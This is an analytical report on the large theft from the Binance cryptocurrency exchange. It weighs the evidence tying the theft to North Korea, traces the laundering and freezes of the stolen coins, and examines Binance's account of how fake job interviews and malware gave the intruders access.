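The address where the coins met may belong to somebody who robbed neither exchange. Thieves often hire launderers or sell coins to them. If North Korean hackers robbed Bitget and another group robbed Binance, but both used the same launderer, the coins could meet at the launderer's address. On the ledgers, this would look the same as one group carrying out both thefts.

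Michael Barnhart's view that Chinese launderers often move the coins lends this objection some support. If he is right, the coins' movements are weaker evidence of who stole them, though he was not arguing that North Korea is innocent.

*North Korean Crypto-to-Fiat Activity* (Owen and També, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, uses 25 interviews with exchanges, investigators, banks and officials to study how North Korea turns cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Owen and També say they also had difficulty separating signs of North Korean activity from signs of the outsiders who help with it, because the laundering networks overlap. They did their research in late 2025, so it covers neither the Bitget nor the Binance theft.

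Overlap between thefts can arise when thieves use outside launderers. After the Bybit theft, the security company ZeroShadow found that North Korea relied on a network of launderers and private traders, many of them Chinese nationals working around the clock. In some cases, outsiders buy the coins at a discount and launder them as their own. About $35 million connected to the DMM Bitcoin theft went to a wallet of Huione Pay, a payments business in Cambodia with branches and a mobile app. Coins stolen by different thieves could easily meet at a business like that.

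Elliptic told Owen and També that stolen coins can change hands at any point, but that this is believed to happen often on the Bitcoin blockchain. The sale isn't seen directly but inferred from changes in how the coins move. Mehta (2026) reported in *Bitget Hacker Swaps Ethereum For Bitcoin As THORChain Rejects Plea* that the Bitget thieves were already using THORChain to turn ether into bitcoin in September. The thieves were more likely to still control the coins if Binance's and Bitget's were combined on Ethereum than if they were combined only after both had become bitcoin, when a launderer may already have owned them.

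Investigators also draw different conclusions from commingling. When coins from two thefts mix, tracers conclude that the same people hold both. But one investigator told Owen and També that when North Korean coins mix with the proceeds of "pig butchering" scams, in which fraudsters befriend people and talk them into fake investments, the coins have probably left North Korean hands. Both readings can be correct, but choosing between them requires the full history of the address. If it received coins only from Binance and Bitget, that would support the case against North Korea, but if it also received scam money, it would look more like a launderer's address.

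### How the tracing firms could reply

The firms could argue that they made the link within hours of the theft, which left little time to find a buyer for billions of dollars in coins that the whole industry was watching. However, Barnhart says TraderTraitor stands out for passing coins on quickly, and any thief could arrange a sale before the attack.

They could also point out that Elliptic found the link at a wallet that White calls one of the theft's "destination wallets". If the attacker sent coins there directly from Binance, the wallet's owner probably took part in the theft or worked closely with the thieves. The owner could instead be a launderer who supplied the address in advance, but that launderer would know the thieves and might be part of the operation.

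Another reply is that tracers look at more than shared addresses. White says North Korean hackers are recognisable by how they fund their wallets and make test transactions before a theft, and by how they launder the coins afterwards. A launderer brought in later would not have taken part in the preparations. Owen and També report that investigators can often tell North Korean groups apart by their "digital fingerprint". Two interviewees from ZeroShadow said the groups keep close to methods they know work.

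This reply is good in principle, but few details are public. Many hackers use Tornado Cash, so its use to fund the Binance attacker's wallet is weak evidence that North Korea was involved. Other thieves can copy habits that tracers have described publicly. White also notes that North Korean hackers keep changing their techniques, which makes it easier to explain away a departure from their usual pattern.

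TRM Labs could answer the objection most directly with its off-chain intelligence. A message between the hackers, or a login record from an account they used, could identify the thieves regardless of who laundered the coins. Evidence from inside Binance could do the same, but outsiders cannot test either kind of evidence.

Even without such evidence, the link still counts for something despite the objection. The objection requires a second group that could carry out the largest cryptocurrency theft on record and then happened to use a launderer who had recently handled coins stolen by North Korea. That is possible, but the coins would be more likely to meet if North Korea had carried out both thefts. How much the link should change a reader's mind depends partly on how likely North Korea was to be the thief in the first place.

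### How much North Korea has stolen

Estimates of North Korea's total differ, partly because they cover different years.

TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, published the day after the theft, counts 100 incidents since 2017. BeInCrypto gives Chainalysis' estimates of North Korean thefts for 2025 and for all years up to then. Greig gives an older estimate from United Nations investigators.

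| Who made the estimate | Period | Amount stolen |
|---|---|---|
| UN investigators | 2017 to 2023 | $3 billion |
| Chainalysis | 2025 | at least $2.02 billion |
| Chainalysis | up to the end of 2025 | at least $6.75 billion |
| TRM Labs | 2017 to October 2026 | about $12.8 billion |
| TRM Labs | 2026, up to October | $7.4 billion |

Subtracting TRM Labs' figure for 2026 from its total leaves $5.4 billion for earlier years, $1.35 billion less than Chainalysis counts. The two firms may price coins differently or start from different years, but they probably also disagree about which thefts were North Korea's, because each total depends on many judgments about attribution.

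Five thefts account for most of the money stolen. TRM Labs puts the combined losses from Binance, Bybit, Bitget, DMM Bitcoin and Ronin (the network behind the game *Axie Infinity*) at $9.1 billion. The other 95 incidents total $3.7 billion, an average of about $39 million each, and the Binance theft was more than 160 times that average.

### The base rate

The base rate here is how often North Korea is responsible for large cryptocurrency thefts in general, before considering the details of this one. TRM Labs attributes 85% of the value stolen in hacks worldwide in 2026 to North Korea, which seems to make it the obvious suspect.

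But the 85% already includes the Binance theft, so using it as evidence about Binance would be circular. Taking the theft out is simple:

- If $7.4 billion is 85% of the total, the total is about $8.71 billion.
- Without Binance's $6.36 billion, the total falls to $2.35 billion.
- North Korea's part falls to $1.04 billion.
- Its share is therefore 1.04 divided by 2.35, or about 44%.

Rounding in the published figures could move this by about two percentage points either way. White quotes a different figure from TRM Labs for 2026, 76%. It fits neither the 85% nor the 44%, so it may cover only part of the year.

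Bayes' rule combines the base rate with the evidence. It uses odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A share of 44% means odds of about 0.79 to 1 that North Korea is responsible. The rule multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if North Korea were responsible than if somebody else were.

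Nobody has measured this ratio for commingling, so these figures are only illustrative. If tracers would find a link like this in 80% of thefts by North Korea and 4% of thefts by others, the ratio is 20 to 1, and the odds become about 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If shared launderers are common, and tracers would find such a link in 60% of North Korean thefts and 20% of others, the ratio is only 3 to 1, and the odds become about 2.4 to 1, a probability of 70%.

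Bitget should arguably be left out of the base rate too, because the accusation against North Korea in that case is one of the things in question. Removing its $387.5 million from both the total and North Korea's part lowers North Korea's share to about 33%.

| Starting probability | After a weak link (3 to 1) | After a strong link (20 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 33% (without Binance or Bitget) | 60% | 91% |
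| 44% (without Binance) | 70% | 94% |
| 85% (with Binance, circular) | 94% | 99% |

A weak link raises the probability that North Korea was responsible from 85% to 94%, and a strong link raises it from 44% to the same 94%. Starting from the circular 85% figure can therefore make weak evidence look strong. If the link is strong, North Korea is probably responsible with either starting point. Most of the disagreement should be about the shared launderer rather than the base rate.

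A share of stolen value is only a rough starting point, because one very large theft can change it greatly. Fortune (2025), citing Chainalysis' figures, reported that three hacks accounted for more than two thirds of the money stolen in 2025, and Bybit alone for roughly 40%. On those numbers, North Korea took a little under 60% of that year's total, but only about 30% if Bybit is excluded.

North Korea's alleged share is different if we count thefts instead of dollars. Greig reports that North Korea is the alleged culprit in three of the large thefts of 2026 before Binance, at Bitget, Kelp and the trading platform Drift, which together make up more than 90% of the $1.04 billion. Grigera Naón mentions two others without blaming North Korea: $319 million from Liquid Network, a secondary blockchain for bitcoin transactions, and about $116 million from owners of Coldcard devices, which store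 bitcoin keys offline. North Korea's share would then be three out of five, or 60%, but five thefts are too few to establish a rate, and the list may be incomplete.

The size of the Binance theft may justify a higher initial probability that North Korea did it. White argues that few attackers have the skill for a theft this large and that North Korea is behind almost all thefts of this size. But very few thefts have exceeded a billion dollars, and the main precedent is the FBI's attribution of Bybit. Most of the culprits in the comparison are also only alleged. If tracers have wrongly blamed North Korea for earlier thefts because of shared launderers, the base rate is too high and the link to Bitget is too weak for the same reason.

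## Where the money went and whether it could be stopped

The thieves stole both stablecoins, which their issuers can freeze, and coins such as bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer. They therefore had to exchange as many stablecoins as they could before issuers such as Tether (USDT) and Circle (USDC) reacted.

### The race to convert

Chainalysis found that the attacker moved $500 million in stablecoins to a wallet set up for swapping. The wallet swapped $325 million of them for ether. Ten minutes later, the attacker sent the remaining $175 million to other wallets, probably to move them before they could be frozen.

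The thieves paid heavily for speed. According to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), a news site's summary of the tracers' findings, the swaps brought in about 122,300 ether. That works out to roughly $2,650 each, when the market price was $2,300 to $2,350. The thieves gave up $40 million, or 12%, to get coins that nobody can freeze. Bitquery, a blockchain data company, put their total loss from bad prices at about $119 million. Half of it went to arbitrage traders and bots, which profit from price differences between markets.

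The attacker also used loans. One wallet deposited 60 million USDT with Aave, a DeFi lending service, and borrowed about 19,760 ether, worth some $46 million, against it. If a borrower doesn't intend to repay, such a loan is in effect a sale of the deposit. Aave then froze the affected markets.

On the Tron blockchain, by contrast, the thieves swapped TRX for stablecoins and deposited them in DeFi services, as EconoTimes' *Chainalysis Tracks Binance Theft Funds Through Tron DeFi* (2026) reported. According to Novaknown, about 300 million USDT is in one of these, the lending platform JustLend. Tether can still freeze USDT there, but a lending service pools its customers' deposits, so freezing the pool's address would also affect customers uninvolved in the theft.

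### Who can freeze what

A stablecoin balance is an entry in a smart contract, and the issuer keeps special rights over that contract. To freeze coins, the issuer sends a transaction that adds the address that holds them to a blocklist. The contract then rejects any transfer from that address, even if the thieves sign it with the correct key.

Novaknown reproduces TRM Labs' count of the freezes up to 00:30 UTC on 30 October:

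| Who acted | What they stopped | First action (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | about 1.77 billion USDT | 21:01 |
| Circle | about 825 million USDC | 21:04 |
| Ripple | 40.5 million RLUSD | 22:01 |
| World Liberty Financial | 27.8 million USD1 | 22:10 |
| Arbitrum Security Council | 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, together about $30 million | 00:08 |

Tether's first freeze came 56 minutes after the theft began. Tether and Circle account for about 96% of the total.

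Ripple could freeze its stablecoin, RLUSD, but not XRP, the coin it is best known for. The thieves kept the stolen XRP, worth about $296 million. They had also sold 48 million RLUSD before Ripple acted, more than the company later froze.

Arbitrum is a network that runs on top of Ethereum. Its Security Council, a committee with emergency powers, moved the coins out of the attacker's wallet without the attacker's signature. Stolen ether can therefore be easier to stop on Arbitrum than on Ethereum itself, where no committee has such powers.

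Blocking bitcoin or ether on its own blockchain would require most of the people who run that network to adopt new software. Most of Ethereum's users did this in 2016 to reverse the theft of coins from an investment fund called The DAO, but some refused, and the network split in two.

According to TRM Labs' figures, the freezes stopped about 42% of the stolen money. Several weeks after the Bybit theft, the share was about 3%. Novaknown attributes the difference to the type of coins stolen, since Binance lost billions in stablecoins while Bybit lost almost entirely ether. Speed also mattered, because the attacker was converting stablecoins until the freezes began.

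### Why the frozen totals differ

| Date | Who gave the figure | Frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October, 23:35 UTC | Binance | $2.54 billion |
| 30 October, 00:30 UTC | TRM Labs | nearly $2.7 billion |
| 30 October | Chainalysis | about $2.8 billion |
| 30 October | Binance | roughly $3 billion |
| 2 November | security experts cited by Greig | about $3 billion |
| 12 November | Associated Press | more than $2.7 billion |
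| 20 November | Elliptic | $2.85 billion, frozen or seized |

Binance's later figure is from Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026), and the figure for 12 November is from Associated Press' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026). Elliptic's figure is from *Binance hack: US$ 2.85 billion frozen, but recovery remains uncertain* (Walker, 2026), a report by the small outlet Radar Digital.

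The increase during the first night reflects new freezes. The later differences are harder to explain. Some of the figures are rounded, and "more than $2.7 billion" could mean $2.85 billion. The sources may also count different things. World Liberty Financial, for example, froze some USD1 that was still in a compromised Binance wallet, and including such coins would raise the total. Falling prices can't explain the differences, because nearly all the frozen coins are stablecoins.

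Circle may also have frozen more after the first night. The US government's forfeiture suit covers about $1.15 billion in USDC, some $325 million more than TRM Labs had counted as frozen by Circle. Elliptic's $2.85 billion is the best single figure because it is the most recent and one of the more precise.

The coverage also uses the figure $2.4 billion for two different sets of assets. EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026) reports that Ari Redbord of TRM Labs said Tether and Circle had frozen about that much in roughly the first hour. But TRM Labs also estimated that the attacker still held $2.4 billion in assets that no issuer can freeze: more than 420,000 ether, worth just under $1 billion, and the 18,270 stolen bitcoin.

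The frozen coins and these holdings account for $5.1 billion of TRM Labs' $6.36 billion total. Most of the other $1.26 billion was in coins such as XRP and SOL, or in stablecoins that the thieves had moved or sold before they could be frozen.

### Thousands of wallets

After the first conversions, the thieves or their launderers began splitting the money. Greig reported on 2 November that Elliptic had counted about 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains and about 40,000 transactions, with funds moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. At that rate, reaching 12,000 wallets would take about three and a half days, nearly all the time that had passed since the theft, so the rate seems to be a round-the-clock average rather than the speed of a short burst.

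Elliptic's co-founder, Tom Robinson, said the laundering was "on autopilot". He thought it was probably automated with human oversight rather than run by an AI agent. Elliptic based its view at least partly on the timing of the transfers, which it said "looks programmed". Regular timing is good evidence of a program, but little evidence of how closely anyone was watching it.

Pierce Vaughn, a senior investigator at Chainalysis, told Greig how such a program might work. He said the launderers had procedures ready, so the next phase started as soon as a wallet received funds or a market had enough coins to trade against. He concluded that they had planned the laundering before the theft. This fits an experienced group like TraderTraitor, though any thief who expected to steal billions would have reason to prepare.

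The pace later slowed. By 20 November, according to Walker, Elliptic had counted more than 27,000 wallets, at least 16 blockchains, about 55 services and 90,000 transactions. That was roughly 15,000 more wallets in 18 days, or about one every 104 seconds.

### From ether to bitcoin

The largest holdings hardly moved at first. By 7 November, Elliptic had traced about $175 million of the stolen assets into roughly 2,300 bitcoin, but the bitcoin taken directly from Binance and the main ether holdings were still in place, according to EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026).

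This changed on 17 November. Walker reports that over the next three days the holders emptied five of the nine largest ether wallets, moving about 488,000 ether worth $860 million. They sent most of it to new addresses without converting it, usually in batches of 12,000. They converted about 39,000 ether, or 8%, to bitcoin through THORChain.

Some of the bitcoin then went through coinjoins, joint transactions that hide which coins belong to whom. Elliptic counted at least 2,310 bitcoin, worth $149 million, that had gone through them by 20 November, about 90% of it since 17 November. None of this came from the 18,270 bitcoin taken directly from Binance, which were still at 19 addresses.

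The FBI's forecast was broadly right for the coins that the launderers converted, but three weeks after the theft they had only moved most of the ether to other wallets.

### Why a list of addresses ages quickly

At a rate of one new wallet every 25 seconds, a complete FBI list would be missing 144 wallets after an hour and nearly 3,500 after a day. Elliptic warned that "a wallet that clears today can receive funds from this cluster hours later". A company that checks a customer only once, against a fixed list, will miss both the new wallets and any later transfers.

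The FBI's request partly solves the problem because it also covers coins that have moved on from the listed addresses, but it sets no limit on the number of transfers. After enough transfers, stolen coins reach people who accepted them in good faith, and each company must decide how many transfers to follow.

Measured by value, the list probably went out of date much more slowly. The 19 bitcoin addresses and the largest ether wallets held well over a billion dollars, which did not move for weeks. Anyone who knew those addresses could recognise the coins when they first moved. There were many fast-changing wallets, but they could have held only part of the money.

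On 18 November the courts of the Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre with its own legal system, granted Binance a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion, with a list of addresses that Binance can update. According to Walker, the order covers about 26,000 addresses, close to Elliptic's count of wallets, and Binance can notify their holders through the blockchain. The amount is the order's upper limit and doesn't mean that anyone has found that much. A court order can't stop a bitcoin transfer and can only put legal pressure on people and companies that handle the coins.

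### The dispute over decentralised services

Greig reports that several platforms responded to calls to block the stolen coins by arguing that they are decentralised and can't stop anyone from making transactions. This is true of some software. If the creators of a smart contract kept no special rights over it, nobody can add a blocklist to stop a thief from using it.

However, most services also have parts that people run, such as a website or the servers that pass on transactions. The FBI addressed its request to some of these people, including the operators of THORChain's computers. One operator's refusal to process a swap achieves little because the others can complete it, but a large enough group could stop it. THORChain had already rejected a plea over the coins stolen from Bitget in September, as Mehta reported.

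Events on the night of the theft weaken the platforms' argument. Aave, a DeFi service, froze markets, and Arbitrum's council took coins out of a wallet. A service that calls itself decentralised may therefore still be able to intervene. Whether it can depends on how its developers built it, which outsiders can often check in the published code.

The platforms argue more convincingly that they shouldn't have this power. A committee that can take a thief's coins can take anyone's, and governments may ask it to. When Aave froze markets, it also affected customers who had done nothing wrong. Novaknown points out that Tether can block an ordinary holder's USDT stablecoins with a single transaction, using the same feature that worked against the thieves.

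Kruw coordinates coinjoins, or joint transactions, for users of Wasabi Wallet, a bitcoin wallet designed for privacy. It never holds the coins, but it has to know which ones are going into each transaction, so it could turn away coins that tracers have linked to the Binance theft. InsideBitcoins' *Kruw coordinator launders stolen funds* (Reiner, 2026) reports that, according to Elliptic, Kruw refuses to turn them away.

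Reiner also writes that Kruw is mixing nearly all the stolen funds, which is a large overstatement. Elliptic found that Kruw coordinated nearly all the coinjoins, and these involved $149 million, or about 2% of the theft. If Kruw blocked the coins, the launderers could look for another coordinator, but a coinjoin with fewer participants gives less cover.

### Turning the coins into cash

After a coinjoin, the thieves still have to find a buyer who pays in ordinary money. The private traders in Owen and També's RUSI study are possible buyers. Such a trader can pay in local currency and resell the coins to other customers. North Korea then needs no exchange account in its own name, and the sale may appear on a blockchain only as an ordinary transfer.

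This makes it hard to say how much the freezes cost North Korea. Michael Barnhart, the DTEX researcher, told Greig that once the money moves, the risk of freezes and tracking "falls entirely on the Chinese criminal syndicates". If the launderers paid a lump sum in advance, North Korea keeps it whatever happens to the coins. If North Korea receives a percentage, it presumably gets less when the launderers lose coins. But Tether and Circle froze most of the stablecoins within hours, and may have done so before anyone had bought them. If so, North Korea bore the loss.

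By 20 November, Elliptic had seen few signs that anyone had turned the coins into cash, according to Walker. Tracers can miss private sales, so some coins may have been sold undetected. But the whole industry was watching the wallets, which held billions of dollars in coins, and few traders could buy that much at once.

Exchanges are the other main way to cash out, and investigators can intervene there because an exchange can lock a customer's account. According to EconoTimes' report on Redbord's interview, further recovery depends on finding the funds at exchanges in time for the authorities to secure them. Investigators may not have long, since more than $1 billion of the coins stolen from Bybit later became untraceable, according to Novaknown. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI official, warned of similar trouble in Greig's article, saying that about half the Binance money seemed to have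 moved so often that recovering more would be "incredibly difficult".

### Frozen, held and recovered

Elliptic's figures for 20 November appear to be the latest full count. It valued the theft at $6.43 billion.

| Where the money was | Amount |
|---|---|
| Frozen or seized | $2.85 billion |
| Still at addresses linked to the theft | $2.35 billion |
| Remainder | $1.23 billion |

Price falls can explain nearly half of the $1.23 billion remainder, so it is not the amount that the thieves have cashed out. Elliptic's valuations imply that by then bitcoin had fallen by about 18% since the theft and ether by about 24%. The 18,270 bitcoin had lost some $265 million in value, and the 584,000 ether that Elliptic counted in early November had lost roughly $300 million. The thieves' losses on bad trades and the coins sent through coinjoins may explain another $270 million or so.

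The falling market also means that Elliptic's $2.35 billion must include coins that weren't in TRM Labs' $2.4 billion three weeks earlier, such as ether that the thieves bought after TRM Labs' count. The coins TRM Labs counted would have been worth only about $1.9 billion on 20 November.

Very little of the money has clearly come back. SomaXBT, an independent investigator, estimates that $32 million, about 0.5% of the theft, has been recovered, but that figure refers to the coins that Arbitrum's council took. The council says the coins can be moved only if the network's governing body, ArbitrumDAO, votes for it. Binance has not confirmed receiving them.

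The FBI said on 12 November that it had seized more than $1.2 billion. According to the Associated Press, a court had given permission to seize or restrain coins that were already part of the frozen total, so the $1.2 billion shouldn't be added to the $2.85 billion. A judge still has to decide who has a legitimate claim to the coins. Binance announced the same day that it had replaced everything stolen, according to Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist*, so Binance, rather than its customers, is now waiting for the frozen coins.

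## How the intruders got in, according to Binance

The movement of the stolen coins is weak evidence of who broke into Binance, because a thief can pass coins to somebody else. Evidence from the company's own computers is more direct. On 3 November, Binance published an account of the break-in on the social network X. Outsiders can check the transfers it describes against the public ledgers, but they must rely on Binance for what happened on its engineers' computers.

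Binance's account involves three engineers, identified only by letters. Engineer A worked in DevOps, running and updating software for the team responsible for the wallets. Engineer C wrote software for the same team. Engineer B was a software engineer who was looking for a new job.

### June: a tampered download

In June, Engineer A searched online for a popular AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program developers use to install other software on Macs, according to Tom's Hardware's *$6 billion Binance heist began with fake job interviews*. He had clicked on a malicious search advertisement, Muncaster reports in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (2026). The Reuters story *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (AsiaOne, 2026) attributes the detail about the advertisement to a person familiar with the incident, who said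 it had placed the tampered version above the real one in the search results.

Binance noticed this infection, replaced the computer and changed all the related passwords, keys and other credentials. This standard response seems to have shut the intruders out, since they later needed another way in. But they still had what they had already learned, including the roles of Engineer A and his colleagues. The press accounts of Binance's report don't mention Binance warning the wallet team or monitoring the team's computers more closely after June.

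Binance treats the June infection as the start of the same campaign. That may well be right, but the evidence isn't public. A malicious advertisement can infect anyone who clicks on it, so ordinary criminals with no particular interest in Binance could have infected the computer. The later steps also make sense without the June infection. The intruders found Engineer B through his profile on a job site, and they could have learned who worked on the wallets from the company's systems once they were inside.

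Investigators could connect the two infections if the malware in both shared code or contacted the same server, and Binance may have found such evidence. If the June infection was unrelated, the known preparation took at most two months instead of nearly five, and its length would be weaker evidence of a state-backed group.

### September: the interviews

In September, someone posing as a project director contacted Engineer B through a genuine recruitment platform, where the engineer's profile showed that he worked at Binance. The company the supposed director claimed to represent did not exist, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026).

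The interviewers took some trouble to win his trust. In the first round, a supposed HR representative shared a social media account with him that had personal photos and videos on it. The second interview took place in a chat app. Constantin also mentions a video call with the company's supposed chief executive, which may have been that same interview. Near the end of it, the interviewer told Engineer B to download an "assignment", a coding test, onto his work computer. (Tom's Hardware describes the malware as disguised as a "coding assistant", probably a misreading of "assignment", the word Muncaster quotes from Binance.)

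The malicious code ran while he was setting up the test, so it could infect the computer without him writing any of the solution. It replaced part of a legitimate development tool with a version that took commands from the intruders' server, which gave them remote control of a computer inside Binance.

This time Binance apparently noticed nothing. It says the malware used several techniques to hide from the computer's security software, and calls it "zero-day malware". A zero-day is normally a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, but Binance seems to mean only that its security software did not recognise the malware. The press accounts describe no unknown flaw, and the intruders didn't need one because Engineer B ran the code himself. The distinction matters for the attribution because writing unfamiliar malware generally takes fewer resources than finding an unknown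 flaw in widely used software.

Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra argued that employers should expect staff to attend job interviews on company time, and should control what they can download and run on work laptops. He conceded that developers' laptops are among the hardest to lock down without getting in the way of their work. Developers run other people's code all the time, so being asked to run a coding test is unlikely to make them suspicious.

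### 20 October: the wallet team's computers

The press accounts describe no activity between the interviews and 20 October. On that day the intruders used Engineer B's computer and an internal AI tool to take over the computers of Engineers A and C. Engineer A had received a new computer and new credentials after June, so this was the second time intruders had compromised him.

The intruders found a token on Engineer A's computer that gave them permission to deploy containers. A token is a digital pass that programs accept in place of a password, and a container is a packaged program that runs on a company's servers. With this token, the intruders could run their own programs on at least some of Binance's servers. Binance had changed Engineer A's credentials in June, so it had presumably issued the token after that. Changing the credentials again would have locked the intruders out, but Binance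 had no reason to do so unless it knew they were back.

None of the accounts of the theft mentions an alert on 20 October or in the nine days that followed. The intruders were using real employees' computers and permissions, so their activity was harder to spot than a tampered download. After the theft, Binance rebuilt the AI tool and its access controls, improved its system for detecting unusual behaviour and strengthened the risk controls on its wallet service. These changes may indicate where Binance thought its defences had failed, but a company that had just lost $6.3 billion would probably have improved all of these areas whether or not they were to blame.

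### 29 October: the launch

Between 17:15 and 19:56 on 29 October, the attacker logged on to Engineer C's computer, used the credentials stolen from Engineer A to deploy a container, and triggered a malicious script. If these times are in UTC, like the others Binance gives, this work ended nine minutes before the first coins moved. The only alert Binance describes came after the transfers had begun.

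It is not clear why the attacker needed two engineers. The person familiar with the incident told Reuters that only a limited number of engineers have direct access to the wallets. Perhaps Engineer C's computer could reach systems that Engineer B's could not, while Engineer A's token gave permission to run a program there.

The script targeted Binance's signing service. AsiaOne reports that the attackers used 50 signing transactions "to manipulate the account". These probably include the ones that gave a smart contract partial control of an Ethereum wallet, because AsiaOne mentions the 50 together with the authorisations that Binance struggled to revoke. Fifty is very few for a wallet like Binance's main Ethereum one, which has sent 18.9 million transactions, so a system that looked for an unusual number of requests would have missed them. A system that checked what each signature allowed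 might have caught them, because ordinary withdrawals don't give a contract the right to move a hot wallet's coins.

### Four minutes, 20 minutes and nearly four hours

Accounts of the theft give three different durations, and all three can be correct.

In the first four minutes, the attacker took the 233.46 million XRP from five hot wallets and, according to Muncaster, the SOL and OP. The XRP was worth about $296 million, less than 5% of the total.

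Most of the money left in roughly 20 minutes, according to TRM Labs. That is at least $3.17 billion, or about $159 million a minute. The XRP left at about $74 million a minute, so the attacker must have taken larger sums soon before or after it. According to Binance, the attacker took the bitcoin after the XRP.

More than half of the money left during the 20-minute burst. The last unauthorised transfer came at 23:56, nearly four hours after the first, and was worth about $7 million at that evening's prices, or 0.1% of the theft.

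Binance's response fell short during the burst of transfers and, in different ways, after it. The burst lasted twenty minutes, which gave employees very little time to read an alert, establish that the transfers were unauthorised and shut down the right system. Only an automatic limit on how much a wallet could send was likely to save most of the money. Binance may have had such limits on ordinary withdrawals, but the attacker's transactions started outside that process.

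After the burst, Binance had time to act, but it had never prepared a way to cancel the smart contract's rights. It canceled them at 00:10, 14 minutes after the last transfer. By then the attacker had stopped or had run out of coins worth moving. Freezes may have helped, since at least one token issuer blocked coins that were still in a compromised Binance wallet.

### How the account changed

In its first notice, published early on 30 October, Binance wrote that the incident "may involve a compromised DevOps engineer's laptop". The attacker had used the laptop to reach a service container and submit withdrawals. Binance promised a full technical account once it had verified the facts.

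The same day, International Business Times' *Binance Saw the Largest Crypto Heist Ever* (2026) reported that Richard Teng, Binance's co-chief executive, had said the process was more complex than simply using one engineer's permissions. On 31 October, EconoTimes reported that Binance had still not established how the breach unfolded. Three days later, the company said the breach had involved three compromised engineers, two separate deceptions and an AI tool.

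The later version of Binance's account mostly adds to the earlier one, which makes the changes less suspicious. Both include the DevOps engineer, the container and the unauthorised transactions. Investigators often start with the damage and work backwards, so it makes sense that they found the laptop with the stolen token before the interview that had led the intruders to it. Teng's remark also fits the later version, in which the attacker combined one engineer's credentials with another's computer.

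The notice of 30 October did not point to a particular group. TRM Labs and Chainalysis had already named TraderTraitor by then, and neither cited a fake interview. The interview is therefore a new clue, not the source of their conclusion. But Binance wrote its report after the FBI had accused North Korea, and investigators who expect a certain culprit can give too much weight to whatever looks familiar. This is a reason for caution about the steps Binance had to infer, such as the link to June, but less so about the interview, which Engineer B could describe himself.

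The account may change again, because Binance attributed it to its "current investigation". On 23 November the company hired the security firms Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains, according to Basis Desk's *Binance Hires Mandiant and SlowMist for Security Audits* (2026), which the site labels as AI-generated. The firms will review Binance's infrastructure and defences, so they may not publish a second account of the theft.

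### What the attackers erased

Some of the evidence is gone because the attackers used the self-destruct mechanism that Teng described. Muncaster, AsiaOne and Constantin do not mention the mechanism in their accounts of the report, and it is unclear which computers it affected.

The malware can't have erased everything, because Binance knows to the minute when the attacker was working on Engineer C's computer and can describe how the September malware behaved. Binance must have recovered some logs, and either part of the malware or clear signs of what it did. Many companies copy such logs to a central server as their computers write them, and malware that deletes itself from a laptop doesn't remove those copies.

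The attackers would also have had trouble erasing evidence that other people held:

- the recruitment platform's records of the false project director's account, possibly with the internet addresses that he connected from
- similar records at the chat app and the social media company
- payment details for the malicious advertisement
- the computer that Binance took from Engineer A in June, if it kept it
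- the transfers on the public ledgers.

The FBI built much of its 2018 case over Sony and WannaCry on the first two kinds of record. It may already have such records in this case. If so, the self-destruct mechanism damaged the FBI's evidence less than it damaged Binance's.

The most important evidence lost is probably the malware. Analysts often connect attacks by finding the same code in both, and they can't do that with a program that has deleted itself. The deletion is weak evidence of who was responsible, because careful intruders of every kind delete their traces. Where logs are missing, Binance's investigators have to infer what happened, and readers of the press accounts can't tell which steps the investigators saw in the logs and which they inferred, so outsiders have to rely more on the company's judgment.

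### What the break-in adds to the attribution

In its report, Binance attributes the theft to North Korea only by citing the FBI. Some coverage implies that the company identified the hackers itself. Tom's Hardware, for example, writes that Binance revealed how "North Korean hackers" had prepared the theft.

Binance itself says that it had detected and stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026, about one every five days. Michael Barnhart, the DTEX researcher, told Reuters that the company was "just getting barraged". If even some of the 57 came from North Korea, the country was trying to break in during the year that somebody succeeded, which makes it a more likely culprit. But the world's largest exchange also attracts other thieves, and Binance only suspects that the 57 were North Korean. It would be more useful to know whether the successful attack shared a server, a false identity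 or a piece of malware with any of the failed ones, but the press accounts report no such comparison.

The fake interview is the detail that best fits TraderTraitor, since North Korean hackers have long approached developers this way. But the method is not unique to them. Barnhart said that experts and officials had warned for years about "North Korean and other hackers" who use false job interviews. The focus on engineers who work with wallets also fits, but anyone who wanted to rob an exchange would look for the same people.

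The other details are consistent with any skilled group. Criminals commonly use malicious advertisements, hidden malware and stolen tokens. Using the signing service required knowledge of Binance's internal systems, which the intruders could have acquired during their nine days on the wallet engineers' computers. A dishonest employee could also have supplied that knowledge, though nothing in Binance's account points to one. The attack shows that the thieves were capable and well prepared, which narrows the list of suspects but doesn't identify the thieves.

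Even so, this evidence addresses a weakness in the blockchain tracing. A shared launderer could explain the link to Bitget's coins, but not the false recruiter, who was part of the break-in. If North Korea is innocent, another group happened to use one of its best-known methods to get in and also to share a launderer with it. Both could be true, especially if the thieves wanted to frame North Korea, but the two together are less likely than either one alone.

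Like Bitget, Binance has a reason to prefer a government as the culprit, and it stresses how "sophisticated" the campaign was. But much of what it disclosed is embarrassing, and a company inventing a flattering story would probably have left it out. Binance had a warning in June, an employee ran a stranger's code on a work computer, and the intruders used one of its own tools against it.

Binance could let others check its account of the intrusion by publishing the malware's digital fingerprints, the addresses of the intruders' servers and the name of the fictitious company. Security companies could then search their own records for matches with earlier attacks. None of the press reports includes any of these details. The risk of helping other attackers is a good reason to withhold details of the signing service but a weaker one to withhold the fictitious company's name, though a request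 from the FBI could justify that.

Mandiant and SlowMist, which also helped Bitget after its theft in September, may be able to make the most useful comparison in private. If both exchanges let them share what they found, they could check, without tracing the stolen coins, whether the same people broke into both.

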